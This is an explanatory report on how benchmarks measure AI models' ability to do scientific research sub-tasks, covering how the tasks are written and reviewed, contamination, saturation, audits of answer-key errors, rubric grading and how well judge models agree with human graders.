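# Measuring whether AI models can do parts of scientific research

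## What a research sub-task is

A research sub-task is a self-contained piece of scientific work, smaller than a project, that a researcher has to complete on the way to a result. Examples include working out what a theory predicts for an experiment, finding out why an assay gave a strange reading, and deciding which measurement to make next. Over the past few years, AI companies and university groups have written large collections of such tasks and given them to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They want to know which parts of scientific research the models can do, and how reliably.

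### One project, taken apart

For example, *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test from the AI company OpenAI, includes a task about maleimide polyacetylene, a plastic that conducts electricity. The task's background gives enough detail to reconstruct at least the outline of the project around it.

The project starts with the choice of a question. Plastics that carry current as electrons (n-type) lag behind those that carry it as positive charges (p-type), so the chemists decide that a better n-type plastic is worth pursuing. Polyacetylene, a long carbon chain, is a promising starting point, but it needs electron-withdrawing groups to accept electrons easily, and these tend to twist the chain out of its plane, which makes it conduct badly. The chemists hypothesize that a maleimide ring built into the chain might attract electrons and still leave the chain flat. From this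 they predict that the lowest empty energy level for an electron should be low and the backbone planar.

The researchers then have to make the plastic. In the route the task describes, a molybdenum catalyst opens ring-shaped molecules and links them into a soluble chain that does not yet conduct. A base and a mild oxidant then convert this chain into the final plastic. In the analysis step, the researchers derive energy levels and conductivities from the spectra and current readings. In the interpretation step, they decide whether those numbers support the flat-chain idea or whether a more ordinary cause, such as an impurity, explains them. They then write up the work. Real projects repeat these steps many times, since a failed synthesis can send researchers back to the hypothesis.

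Wang and colleagues gave a model one part of this work. The model is told the material, the catalyst and the reagents, and must explain why the plastic is made in two stages, how the conversion can work under such mild conditions, which features of the structure control its electronic properties, and what the method offers the field. The model does not choose the problem or do any lab work.

### Two working definitions

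Each task in the research half of FrontierScience is meant to represent a sub-problem that a PhD researcher might need to solve during a project, and to take at least three to five hours. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025), which announced the test, adds that the tasks are "self-contained" and "multi-step". The hours are a design target, and there are no timings to compare them with because Wang and colleagues did not have other scientists attempt the tasks.

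Liu, Ho and colleagues, in *LifeSciBench*, started from activities instead of hours. Their test, also from OpenAI, covers only the life sciences. They surveyed practising scientists about the workflows they use most often in applied research and grouped the replies into seven:

- evidence handling, which means extracting, comparing and combining evidence from papers, figures, regulatory documents or data
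- analysis of biological, chemical or experimental data, whether statistical, computational or mechanistic
- design and optimization of molecules, assays, experiments, DNA constructs or protocols
- scientific reasoning, such as explaining a mechanism, evaluating a hypothesis or identifying a cause
- validation and operations, which takes in troubleshooting, quality control and judging whether a plan is feasible
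- translation, the work of connecting laboratory evidence to patients, trial design and safety
- scientific communication for a particular audience or decision

The two definitions only partly overlap. The plastics task would count as scientific reasoning on the LifeSciBench list if it were biology. A twenty-minute search for the fault in a protocol is also on that list, but it is much shorter than FrontierScience's three hours. The list also reflects its sources, which were a survey about applied research and task writers who each had at least two years in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. An astronomer's version would not include translation. Neither definition includes choosing what to work on, which was the first step of the plastics project.

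### Exam questions, projects and discoveries

An exam question can look a lot like research, but it has one right answer, which an examiner can check at a glance. One biology question comes from the other half of FrontierScience, which former science-olympiad medallists and coaches wrote. It describes cells that receive a drug blocking an enzyme that untangles DNA. The RNA from a certain gene then comes out shorter than the gene's sequence predicts, but when a second drug is added, most of the RNA has the expected length. The test-taker must say what drives the change in splicing. The accepted answer is the speed at which RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies the gene, moves along it. That phrase is enough for the exam, but a researcher with the same result would also want to know what else the two drugs do to a cell and which control to run next.

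An exam question can be very hard without being a research task. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, presents Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions are hard for specialists but have settled answers. Many research sub-tasks are open-ended, so an answer can't be judged by comparing it with a single number, expression or phrase.

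A research project is longer than its sub-tasks, its steps depend on one another, and somebody has to work out what those steps are. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks leave out collaboration across fields, the generation of new data, and limits of money and logistics. A model that succeeds on the sub-tasks may not be able to complete a whole project, so that ability has to be tested separately.

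A discovery is a result that is true, new and worth having. *From Solvers to Research*, a 2026 survey of AI in formal mathematics, says that a computer-checked proof establishes a formal result under stated assumptions, but that "novelty, significance, and human contribution require separate evidence". Full marks on a chemistry sub-task likewise show only that the model's answer agrees with what an expert already knew. OpenAI makes no larger claim for FrontierScience. It places the test "upstream" of novel discoveries, which it calls the most important benchmark.

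### Three borderline cases

Some LifeSciBench tasks are very small, such as naming the germline (the inherited antibody gene) behind an engineered antibody or computing how many combinations a design allows. Scientists have to do these tasks, and a project can stall until someone does. They are therefore sub-tasks under the definition at the top of this section, though FrontierScience would exclude them. But they show little about a model's judgement. Liu and colleagues report that 79% of their tasks need several steps of reasoning or decision-making, so an overall score mixes those tasks with the other fifth or so that do not.

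A LifeSciBench task at the other end of the range uses gene-activity data from a slide of cervical cancer tissue. The model has to sort the spots on the slide into four groups, name the main cell type in each, and recommend one or two targeted therapies for the patient. The task resembles a small project, going from nearly raw data to a clinical recommendation. It is still a sub-task because somebody else chose the patient, the technique and the number of groups, and because the model gets no new results that could make it revise its recommendation.

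Mathematics is the hardest case to classify. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions whose answers they had found in their own research but not yet made public. Most are lemmas, intermediate results from larger works, with proofs of roughly five pages or less. The group divides mathematical research into choosing questions, developing theories, and finding and proving answers, and tests only the last. That makes each question a sub-task, but the proofs had never appeared anywhere, so a model that finds one by a different route has produced some new mathematics. In the follow-up, *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report that one system did this, solving a problem on random differential equations by a novel approach that impressed the referees. People had still chosen the question and judged that it mattered. Abouzaid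 and colleagues also remark that identifying such lemmas as the crucial steps takes significant effort. Dividing a project into sub-tasks is part of the research, and in all of these tests people had already done it.

### How a test works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so that different models take the same test. In the simplest setup, the model receives a task and replies once. An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps. It might search the literature, run code, read the error message and try again, or, in some setups, operate laboratory equipment. Many tasks come with artifacts, which are files such as a gel image, a DNA sequence or a table of readings.

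For open-ended tasks, an expert writes a rubric, a list of separately scored criteria for that one task. The rubric for the cervical cancer slide gives ten points for recognizing that none of the groups consists of immune cells, and three more for acknowledging that checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that release immune cells to attack a tumour, may therefore do little. The share of points an answer earns is its rubric score. The pass rate is the share of tasks on which the answer reaches a threshold, usually 70% of the points. Expert graders are slow and expensive, so a second language model, the judge model, usually does the marking.

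Contamination or the lack of a human baseline can make a score hard to interpret. A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data, in which case the model may be recalling answers when it appears to reason. To avoid this, test makers write new questions and keep some unpublished as a held-out set. Wang and colleagues released 160 questions and held out the rest, so a much higher score on the public questions would suggest contamination. A human baseline is the score of qualified people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Without one, readers can't tell whether 60% is poor or better than most professors would score. FrontierScience has no human baseline, and Wang and colleagues note that getting one may require experts in each narrow speciality.

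### Why multiple-choice tests stopped being informative

A benchmark also becomes saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. The standard example is GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Developers mostly report scores on its Diamond subset. According to *GPQA Diamond*, a page by the model-testing company Vals AI, this subset consists of 198 questions that expert validators answered correctly but no more than one in three non-experts did.

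One question in the GPQA style gives two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds and asks which of four energy differences is large enough to tell them apart. A short-lived state has an uncertain energy, and the uncertainty is about the reduced Planck constant divided by the lifetime. For the shorter-lived state, that is 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ eV·s divided by 10⁻⁹ s, or roughly 7 × 10⁻⁷ eV. Only one option, 10⁻⁴ eV, is larger. The solver needs one formula and one division, and can tell from the spacing of the options how rough the estimate can be.

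When GPQA came out in November 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39%, and Wang and colleagues put the expert baseline at 70%. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that a new model, o1, scored 77.3% on the Diamond questions, up from 50.6% for GPT-4o, and that o1 had beaten the PhD holders the company had recruited for comparison. GPT-5.2 reached 92% two years after the test's release. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 96.0% for that model, and an independent run in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gave 96.3%.

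The 70% figure is less reliable than it looks. It probably comes from people OpenAI recruited in 2024, who scored just under 70% according to a press report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. Artificial Analysis gives 65% for PhD experts. The usual comparison with GPT-4 may therefore be between a model and people who did not answer the same questions. This uncertainty hardly matters now, because the best models score at least 25 points above either figure.

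Vals AI no longer runs GPQA on new models. In its table of 1 September 2026, seventeen models score between 92.4% and 95.5%, a spread of six questions. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures how close the leading models are with the index S = exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models divided by the standard error of that gap. An S close to 1 means that the leaders are indistinguishable. For Vals AI's top five, S is about 0.97, in the highest of the index's five bands. But the formula's default raises S by treating a test of n questions as if it had only √n, here 14 instead of 198. With all 198 counted, S drops to about 0.64, which is "moderate". The stronger reason to call GPQA saturated is that a model scoring 96% has only eight questions left to gain.

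Many benchmarks besides GPQA are saturated. Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference to saturation, which is evidence that contamination isn't the main cause, but weak evidence because only eight of the 60 benchmarks were private.

Even before GPQA scores reached their ceiling, a high score was weak evidence that a model could do research. OpenAI cautioned in 2024 that o1 was not "more capable than a PhD in all respects", only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes older benchmarks as text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do within hours, and advises test makers to give up at least one of these features. Open-ended research sub-tasks give up easy grading, so their scores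 depend on someone's rubric and, usually, on how a judge model interprets it. Sub-tasks with images and data files also give up the text-only format.

### Which evidence answers which question

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) restates the claim that AI can do research as a template: some tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, will accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and quality. Claims about AI in the experimental sciences need the same details filled in, and different kinds of evidence provide different details.

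- Rubric-graded tasks measure how much of an expert's answer a model can produce, and in which fields.
- Derivations, proofs and data analyses with checkable answers settle whether the model got it right, with less room for argument about the marking.
- Would a model read a result, or choose the next experiment, as well as the scientists who were there? Tests built from real laboratory records can answer that.
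- Hypotheses that experts judge and laboratories then test show whether ideas that look good on paper survive an experiment.
- Reproductions of published papers show whether a model can hold a long chain of sub-tasks together.
- Laboratory trials can measure uplift, the improvement in people's performance that access to a model causes, by comparing them with people who work without it.
- Case reports establish that something has happened at least once, and under how much supervision. They can't give a success rate, because failures seldom get written up.
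- Usage records and surveys reveal which sub-tasks scientists actually hand over, and whether they think it helps.

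## How scientists write and check open-ended research tasks

A score on a rubric-graded task is only as good as the task. Someone has to write a problem, decide what a good answer contains, and have colleagues check both for mistakes. OpenAI organized this work differently for FrontierScience than for LifeSciBench.

### A task's way into FrontierScience

One sample task from the research half of FrontierScience concerns a nickel-containing phthalocyanine, one of a class of ring-shaped molecules that absorb light strongly and accept electrons easily. The model must explain how modifying the nitrogen atoms that bridge the ring's parts changes the ring's electronic structure, spectra and reactivity, and which method of synthesis makes such changes possible.

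Forty-five scientists wrote the research tasks. Wang and colleagues describe them as professors, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral candidates, but also state in a caption that all 45 have PhDs, which doctoral candidates don't have yet. For each task, the writer submitted a question, a ten-point rubric, a worked solution that would earn full marks, and notes on the subfield, the difficulty and any sources of inspiration.

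The writers followed rules on originality, difficulty and verifiability. An original problem had to come from the writer's own area of active research and could not already be published. A writer who started from a published paper had to change the question or the answer substantially. The difficulty target was three to five hours, which the paper's main text describes as the time a researcher needs to complete the task, but an appendix describes as the time needed "to draft" it. Writers were also instructed to test problem solving rather than prose, search or knowledge of recent events.

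To be verifiable, each rubric item had to state a condition that a grader could check independently of the other items. A person and a model grading the same answer were supposed to give scores within half a point of each other. For example, one task about waves in a magnetized plasma limits the derivation to the first two harmonics, and its rubric gives one point for keeping only those two terms of an infinite sum.

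After an expert wrote a question, at least two others checked the question, rubric and solution against the guidelines. If the writer and a reviewer disagreed, they had to reach a consensus or drop the question. After revision, experts in each field reviewed the whole collection and cut the research tasks from more than 200 to a published set of 60, with 20 each from physics, chemistry and biology.

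Comparing a model's scores on the public and private tasks is an imperfect check for contamination. If the meta-reviewers picked the best tasks for publication, the private ones may be vaguer or contain more errors, so a model could score differently on the two sets without having seen either.

The phthalocyanine rubric suggests that reviewers can also miss problems. It gives one point for describing a particular synthesis, in which a sulfur compound links four building blocks, and explaining how the size of the accompanying metal ion influences it. Other points depend on comparing rings with 16 and 17 shared electrons. The question mentions neither the synthesis nor those electron counts. A chemist who knows the work behind the task can supply these details, but another might discuss different modifications that fit the question just as well. The sample answer that OpenAI published with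 the rubric discusses rings with 20 or 22 electrons and earns nothing for the synthesis. These items seem to test familiarity with one result more than problem solving.

### How LifeSciBench differs

LifeSciBench's 173 writers all had PhDs and industry experience. A contractor, Tacit, coordinated them, and five of its staff are among the paper's authors. The writers phrased their tasks as requests to a knowledgeable colleague.

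In one task, the model reviews a study of liver biopsies from 80 patients with a fatty-liver disease and 40 healthy people. The study's authors used an "epigenetic clock", which estimates age from chemical marks on DNA, and concluded that the patients' livers were aging faster. The task's writer built several mistakes into the analysis. For example, the authors used a clock developed on blood, and they averaged readings from pairs of probes without checking that both probes had the same design.

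Liu and colleagues had reviewers check every task in four ways:

- The question and rubric had to match, so that the rubric made no demands that the question didn't.
- The task had to require scientific judgement of the kind real work needs, beyond memory or simple lookup.
- The facts had to rest on the supplied evidence, accepted science or expert judgement, without overstating certainty.
- Spelling, grammar and formatting had to be clean enough not to interfere with grading.

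The first check addresses the problem with the phthalocyanine task, but it leaves room for interpretation. In the liver task, the question is whether the study's data processing was appropriate. The rubric gives four of its 68 points for recognizing that one step was inappropriate, and ten more for naming the specific procedure that should replace it. A good peer reviewer would probably suggest a replacement, so the item is defensible. Still, an answer that rejects the step for the right reason but doesn't name the replacement gets only four of these 14 points.

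Writers could revise a task as many times as needed. Accepted tasks went through an average of six rounds of automated review and at least two rounds of expert review. Each needed either a verifiable correct answer or at least 90% agreement among experts in the field. Liu and colleagues don't report how many experts judged each task. If there were fewer than ten, the 90% rule required unanimity. The rule makes the grading more dependable, but it removes questions on which good scientists disagree, which are a large part of research.

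Then 453 experts who had not written any of the tasks rated the collection. They averaged 12 years of experience in their field, and 97% held a doctorate.

| What the experts judged | Strongly agreed | Agreed overall |
|---|---|---|
| The task reflects realistic life-science work | 86.8% | 98.3% |
| It tests the right reasoning and skills | 86.4% | 98.1% |
| It rests on suitable evidence or consensus | 77.1% | 96.5% |
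| It is a strong evaluation task overall | 79.1% | 96.6% |

The figures are from the preprint. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) reports the same figures, except that strong agreement on realism is 90.4% instead of 86.8%.

These ratings are good evidence that the tasks resemble life scientists' work, but weaker evidence that the rubrics are right, because the experts rated the tasks without having to solve them. Liu and colleagues report no ratings of other tests for comparison, so it is hard to know how unusual 96% agreement is. Although the raters were independent of the writers, both groups were paid, and the same contractor coordinated them.

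### Keeping the tasks that models fail

The FrontierScience writers tried their draft tasks on OpenAI's internal models. If a model scored highly, they discarded the task or changed it significantly. This keeps a new test from being too easy at release, but it also biases the scores.

Suppose scientists write 100 draft tasks, and two equally good models, A and B, each pass 50 of them. Both pass 30 of the tasks, and each passes 20 that the other fails. The test makers use A as their filter and throw out every task it passes. Of the 50 tasks that remain, A passes none and B passes 20. A's developer then releases a better model, A2, which passes every task A did and ten more.

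| Invented model | Score on all 100 drafts | Score on the 50 remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A, the filter | 50% | 0% |
| B, an equally good rival | 50% | 40% |
| A2, the successor to A | 60% | 20% |

The best of the three models now scores half as high as B. How far a filter distorts the comparison depends on how much the models' abilities overlap. If B passed exactly the same tasks as A, both would fall to zero and the comparison between them would still be fair. The effect in FrontierScience is probably much smaller than in this example, because models' answers vary, so a model may later pass a task it once failed, and because the writers revised some tasks instead of dropping them.

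Wang and colleagues say they expect the test to be biased against OpenAI's models. An OpenAI model still came first in their initial results, so the filter can't explain its lead and may have reduced it. A pass rate of 25% on a test filtered this way does not mean that a model can do a quarter of the sub-tasks that scientists meet, because the writers removed or altered many that models could do. In the example, A2 passes 60% of what the scientists originally wrote.

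Liu and colleagues describe no such filter for LifeSciBench. On about a fifth of its tasks, at least three of the five tested models pass half the time or more. Its scores are therefore easier to interpret as the share of ordinary work that models can do, at least within the applied life sciences.

Filtering can also raise the share of faulty questions. Suppose that ten of 100 draft questions have a wrong answer key, and that a model answers 70% of the other 90 correctly. It fails the remaining 27, and it also fails all ten faulty questions, because even correct answers to them are marked wrong. A test made from the model's failures would have 37 questions, and 27% of them would be faulty, up from 10% of the drafts.

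### What audits have found

Humanity's Last Exam seems to have ended up with wrong answers because of how its questions were selected and reviewed. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool. The makers kept questions that leading models failed. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

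In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, used its own search agent and outside experts to audit the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos traces the errors to the rule for selecting questions. A contradiction with a published paper doesn't prove an answer wrong, since papers contain mistakes too. Scale AI, one of the test's makers, later did its own check and estimated the error rate at 18%. Even that would be far too high for a test on which developers advertise gains of a few points.

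A larger audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. It combined judgements from outside specialists with repeated attempts by several models, and in-house experts made the final decision. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected wrong answers, and others repaired missing assumptions, faulty explanations or formatting. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised test, and gained 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

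Some of that gain may come from the method. The team works at Alibaba, which develops its own models, and it treated agreement between models and the answer key as one sign that a question was sound. Questions were therefore more likely to be approved if models' answers matched the key, which is the reverse of FrontierScience's filter. But the gain was much larger on the faulty questions, which suggests that models had often been losing points for good answers.

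HLE-Diamond is a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam from the same makers. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes it as 1,000 questions, split evenly between reasoning and knowledge, with images in 272 of them. Artificial Analysis now lists the original exam as a legacy test.

More careful review does not necessarily solve the problem. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems with definite answers, written and reviewed by expert mathematicians. When Epoch AI, which runs it, had a random sample reviewed a second time, about one problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked these flags, Epoch AI announced in June, in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, that it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Together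 these made up 42% of the original 350 problems, about eight times the earlier estimate. Problems that take a specialist hours to solve are also hard to check by reading, and two reviews of a FrontierScience task may miss errors for the same reason.

Easier tests tend to have fewer errors. MMLU is an older multiple-choice test covering many subjects. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who ran 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions and found wrong answer keys for 63, or about 1%. The true number may be higher, since comparing models' answers with the key can't reveal a mistake when the models give the same wrong answer.

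One wrong criterion in a rubric of 25 usually affects only a small part of a model's score, whereas a wrong answer key makes it lose the whole question. But a rubric has many more places for an error. If 1% of LifeSciBench's 19,020 criteria were wrong and the errors fell at random, about 22% of its tasks would contain at least one. Most of these errors would hardly affect the average score, but some could push an answer below the 70% pass mark. Neither OpenAI team estimates how many errors remain in its test.

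### Nobody knows how well people would do

Errors of this kind would be easier to spot if other scientists had taken the tests. If specialists in phthalocyanine chemistry earned only five points out of ten on the nickel task, the rubric would most likely be at fault. FrontierScience has no such check. The writer of each task also wrote its rubric, so the writer's own solution earns full marks, but that isn't evidence that another expert would reach the pass mark of seven.

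Wang and colleagues leave a human baseline to future work and suggest deriving one from a consensus of specialists. Finding the right specialists is difficult because their expertise must match the question. If a plasma physicist fails a question about phthalocyanines, that doesn't show how hard the question is for a chemist.

The work needed to set a specialist baseline seems manageable. If each task takes three to five hours, one attempt at all 60 would take 180 to 300 hours, and three attempts at each would take 540 to 900. OpenAI found 453 experts to rate LifeSciBench. A baseline on even a dozen tasks would show whether specialists typically score nine points or five.

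Liu and colleagues report no human baseline for LifeSciBench either, although theirs would have been easier to obtain. Their tasks come from common industrial workflows, and they already had hundreds of experienced reviewers. The models could browse the internet and had to answer in a single response. For a fair comparison, people would need the same files, internet access, and a stated amount of time.

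### The company that makes the test also sells the models

OpenAI commissioned and ran both tests, and it sells models that it scored on them. This could affect the results even if nobody cheats, because the company decides which tasks count as important, which rivals to include and how to set up each model. Reasonable people could make those choices in its favour without noticing.

In the FrontierScience comparison, OpenAI ran its newest model, GPT-5.2, at the "xhigh" setting for reasoning effort and the other reasoning models at "high". Raising the effort setting increased GPT-5.2's score on the research tasks from 18% to 25%. The choice may have been fair if "high" was the most that the rival models offered, but a neutral tester would have had to justify it. In LifeSciBench, three of the five models were OpenAI's, and none came from Anthropic, one of its main competitors. GPT-Rosalind,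 OpenAI's specialized model for the life sciences, came first, and OpenAI's announcement of the results ends with an invitation to request access to it.

OpenAI has partly addressed the problem. The LifeSciBench preprint discloses that the company built the test and that its models are among those tested, and it advises readers to interpret the results "with this institutional context in mind". For FrontierScience, the company's selection of tasks worked against its own models. It also published 60 of the research tasks with their rubrics, so anyone can run them on any model.

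A company's models do not always score highest on its own test. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), tested how reliably 18 models from several companies answer easy questions. A rival's model came first with 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). That is reassuring about this test, but it doesn't settle whether other tests favor their makers' models, and a company may be less inclined to publish a test that its models do badly on.

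Having an outside organization run the test helps only if the company can't see all the questions. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but Epoch AI runs it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions and can see the problems and solutions for all but 50. Epoch AI can use those 50 to check whether an OpenAI model does better on questions the company has seen. The private FrontierScience tasks don't allow this check, because OpenAI holds them itself.

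Outsiders may find LifeSciBench harder to check than FrontierScience. Liu and colleagues warn that licensing, privacy, commercial secrecy and biological safety may limit what they release. Some of those limits are sensible, since a task about engineering a pathogen should not be public. But an outside group could run the restricted tasks under a confidentiality agreement and report the scores.

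## How open-ended answers are graded

Grading an open-ended answer means giving an essay a numerical score. OpenAI published a partly marked answer to the nickel phthalocyanine task, so readers can follow the marking point by point.

### One answer, marked

The task is to explain how chemists can change the bridging nitrogen atoms in a phthalocyanine ring and how this affects the ring. The ring's properties depend largely on the number of electrons shared around it. An ordinary phthalocyanine has 18, which makes it aromatic, or unusually stable. A ring with 16 is antiaromatic and reacts easily. A ring with 17 has an unpaired electron, which makes it a radical.

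The rubric is worth ten points. OpenAI printed six of the criteria, each worth one point, and a shortened version of the answer.

| Criterion | What earns the full point | What the printed answer says | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of the usual synthesis | All the bridges form at once in a single step, so chemists have little control over them | The same | 1 |
| The new synthesis | A sulfur compound links four units, and the size of the accompanying metal ion affects whether they close into a ring | New methods exist | 0 |
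| Magnetic resonance (NMR) | Signals from the 16-electron ring shift in the direction typical of antiaromatic rings; the unpaired electron broadens those from the 17-electron ring | Loss of aromaticity causes "atypical" patterns | 0.5 |
| Electrochemistry | The 16-electron ring can gain two electrons in turn, becoming a radical and then aromatic; the 17-electron ring converts easily in both directions | Attached groups shift the voltages at which the ring gains or loses electrons | 0.5 |
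| Light absorption | The 16-electron ring absorbs weakly; the 17-electron ring also absorbs in the near infrared | Attached groups shift absorption to longer wavelengths | 0.5 |
| Reactivity | Hydroxide opens the 16-electron ring and hydrazine enlarges it, which relieves the antiaromatic strain | Electron-rich groups help reactions at the ring's edge | 0 |

The answer earns 2.5 of these six points. Even with full marks on the other four, it would reach only 6.5 and fail.

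The half points look generous, since the same general remarks could apply to many dyes. The answer also includes the mistaken claim that electron-donating groups lower the energy of the ring's lowest empty orbital. They normally raise it, and none of the six criteria deducts a point for this error.

Wang and colleagues used GPT-5, at "high" reasoning effort, as the judge for all of FrontierScience. For each research task, GPT-5 received the problem, the rubric and the answer, but not the writer's worked solution. Wang and colleagues told it to go through the rubric item by item and then return one total. They also told it to follow the rubric even where it seemed wrong, which makes the marking more uniform but prevents the judge from giving credit for a good answer that the rubric's writer did not foresee.

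### Why the pass rate is lower than the score

An answer passes a FrontierScience research task if it earns at least seven of the ten points. To see what this rule does to the results, suppose that a rubric has ten one-point criteria and that a model meets each of them independently with probability p. Its chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(10, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 7, 8, 9 and 10,

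where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k criteria out of ten. At p = 0.5, all 1,024 patterns of hits and misses are equally likely, and 120 + 45 + 10 + 1 = 176 of them have at least seven hits.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Average score | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 points | 17% |
| 60% | 6 points | 38% |
| 70% | 7 points | 65% |

A model that improves from five points to six more than doubles its pass rate. The pass threshold also amplifies a judge's errors. If a model meets half of the criteria, but the judge wrongly gives it credit for one in ten of the criteria it misses, its pass rate rises from 17% to 27%.

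Real criteria aren't independent. Someone who never thinks of a 16-electron ring will lose points for the ring's spectra, electrochemistry and reactivity. If every answer met either all ten criteria or none, the pass rate would equal the average score.

Liu and colleagues report both the average score and the pass rate for LifeSciBench, where a pass requires 70% of the points. GPT-Rosalind earned 57.6% of the points on average but passed only 36.1% of the time. Tasks have an average of 25 criteria. If every task had exactly 25, all independent and equally weighted, a model with that average score would pass only about 10% of the time. The actual pass rate is higher, probably because tasks differ in difficulty and related criteria tend to be met or missed together.

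On 109 of the 750 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half of the points on average but passed less than 20% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that its answers on these tasks were plausible but missed a required constraint, relied on the wrong evidence or left a calculation unfinished. Such answers might still be useful to a scientist who wants a draft to correct, for whom the average score is the better guide. The pass rate matters more to someone who wants to use the answer as it stands.

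### When one mistake ruins the answer

A pass doesn't guarantee that an answer is usable either. One LifeSciBench task asks for a plan to join three pieces of DNA and insert them into a circular carrier. The method cuts each piece to leave short single-stranded ends, and neighbouring pieces join only if their ends match. The rubric appears to total 100 points, and a plan loses six if one primer (the short strand that defines where a copied piece begins) has the wrong end. An otherwise perfect plan would score 94 and pass easily, but the pieces would not join as intended.

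*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) asks AI agents to carry out whole physics projects. It divides its grading criteria into blockers, which the work must meet to be scientifically valid, and non-blockers. An agent scores zero if it fails any blocker or if its numbers fail an automatic check. Otherwise, a judge gives each non-blocker a mark s of 0, 1 or 2, and the score is 100 × Σws / (2Σw), where w is the weight that the task's author gave the criterion.

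*From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026), which describes another physics test, also separates validity from quality. Its rubrics have twenty half-point criteria, but whether the agent has resolved the research question is decided separately and doesn't depend on reaching a certain total.

When an answer must meet every strict requirement, or blocker, to pass, one wrong verdict from the judge can fail a good answer. If there are five blockers and the judge assesses each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, a correct answer passes only 77% of the time. Blockers work best when a program can check them or when the judge is very reliable.

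### Do judge models agree with people?

Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested this on a large scale in *ProfBench*. The team, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, had 38 professionals write 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. The professionals also wrote the criteria and marked three models' answers against them, which produced 7,347 yes-or-no verdicts, each on whether one answer met one criterion. When two more people with the same expertise marked 1,127 of these again, their agreement was 0.912 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, so the criteria were evidently clear to people.

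Judge models did less well. The team measured them with macro-F1, which calculates one score for "met" verdicts and another for "not met", each penalizing both wrong verdicts and missed cases, and averages the two. A perfect judge scores 100. GPT-5 at high effort, the judge used for FrontierScience, scored 78.3 overall, with 90.2 in physics but only 68.2 in chemistry. No other judge scored above 70.2 in chemistry, so the difficulty may lie in the chemistry criteria or the human verdicts rather than GPT-5. GPT-5 may also be a better judge in FrontierScience than these figures suggest, because there it saw the original task, which the ProfBench judges did not.

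Many of the errors cancelled out, so GPT-5's average marks for the three models were within 1.3 percentage points of the human marks. An average score can be accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong. A pass rate is more easily distorted, because errors in both directions still move individual answers across the threshold.

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared three judges with nine human annotators on 303 long reports from AI research assistants. The questions ranged from AI to consumer advice, and the annotators had technical backgrounds but were not specialists in every topic. Agreement, again measured by macro-F1, was 0.72 to 0.76 when the only options were "met" and "not met", and 0.53 to 0.57 when graders could also choose "partially met". Some of that drop is expected, because it is harder to agree on three options than on two. The lower agreement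 is still a concern for the phthalocyanine rubric, in which three of the six printed marks are half points.

Including short examples in the grading criteria raised agreement by up to about 4 percentage points, but agreement fell by about 20 points when a language model expanded the criteria.

Two judges can also give the same answers quite different scores. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade three AI research assistants on 65 questions about AI research. The judges agreed on 78.5% of the individual criteria, but OpenAI's assistant scored 62% with Claude as the judge and 77% with Gemini. Both judges ranked the three assistants in the same order, although the gap between the top two was statistically significant only with Claude.

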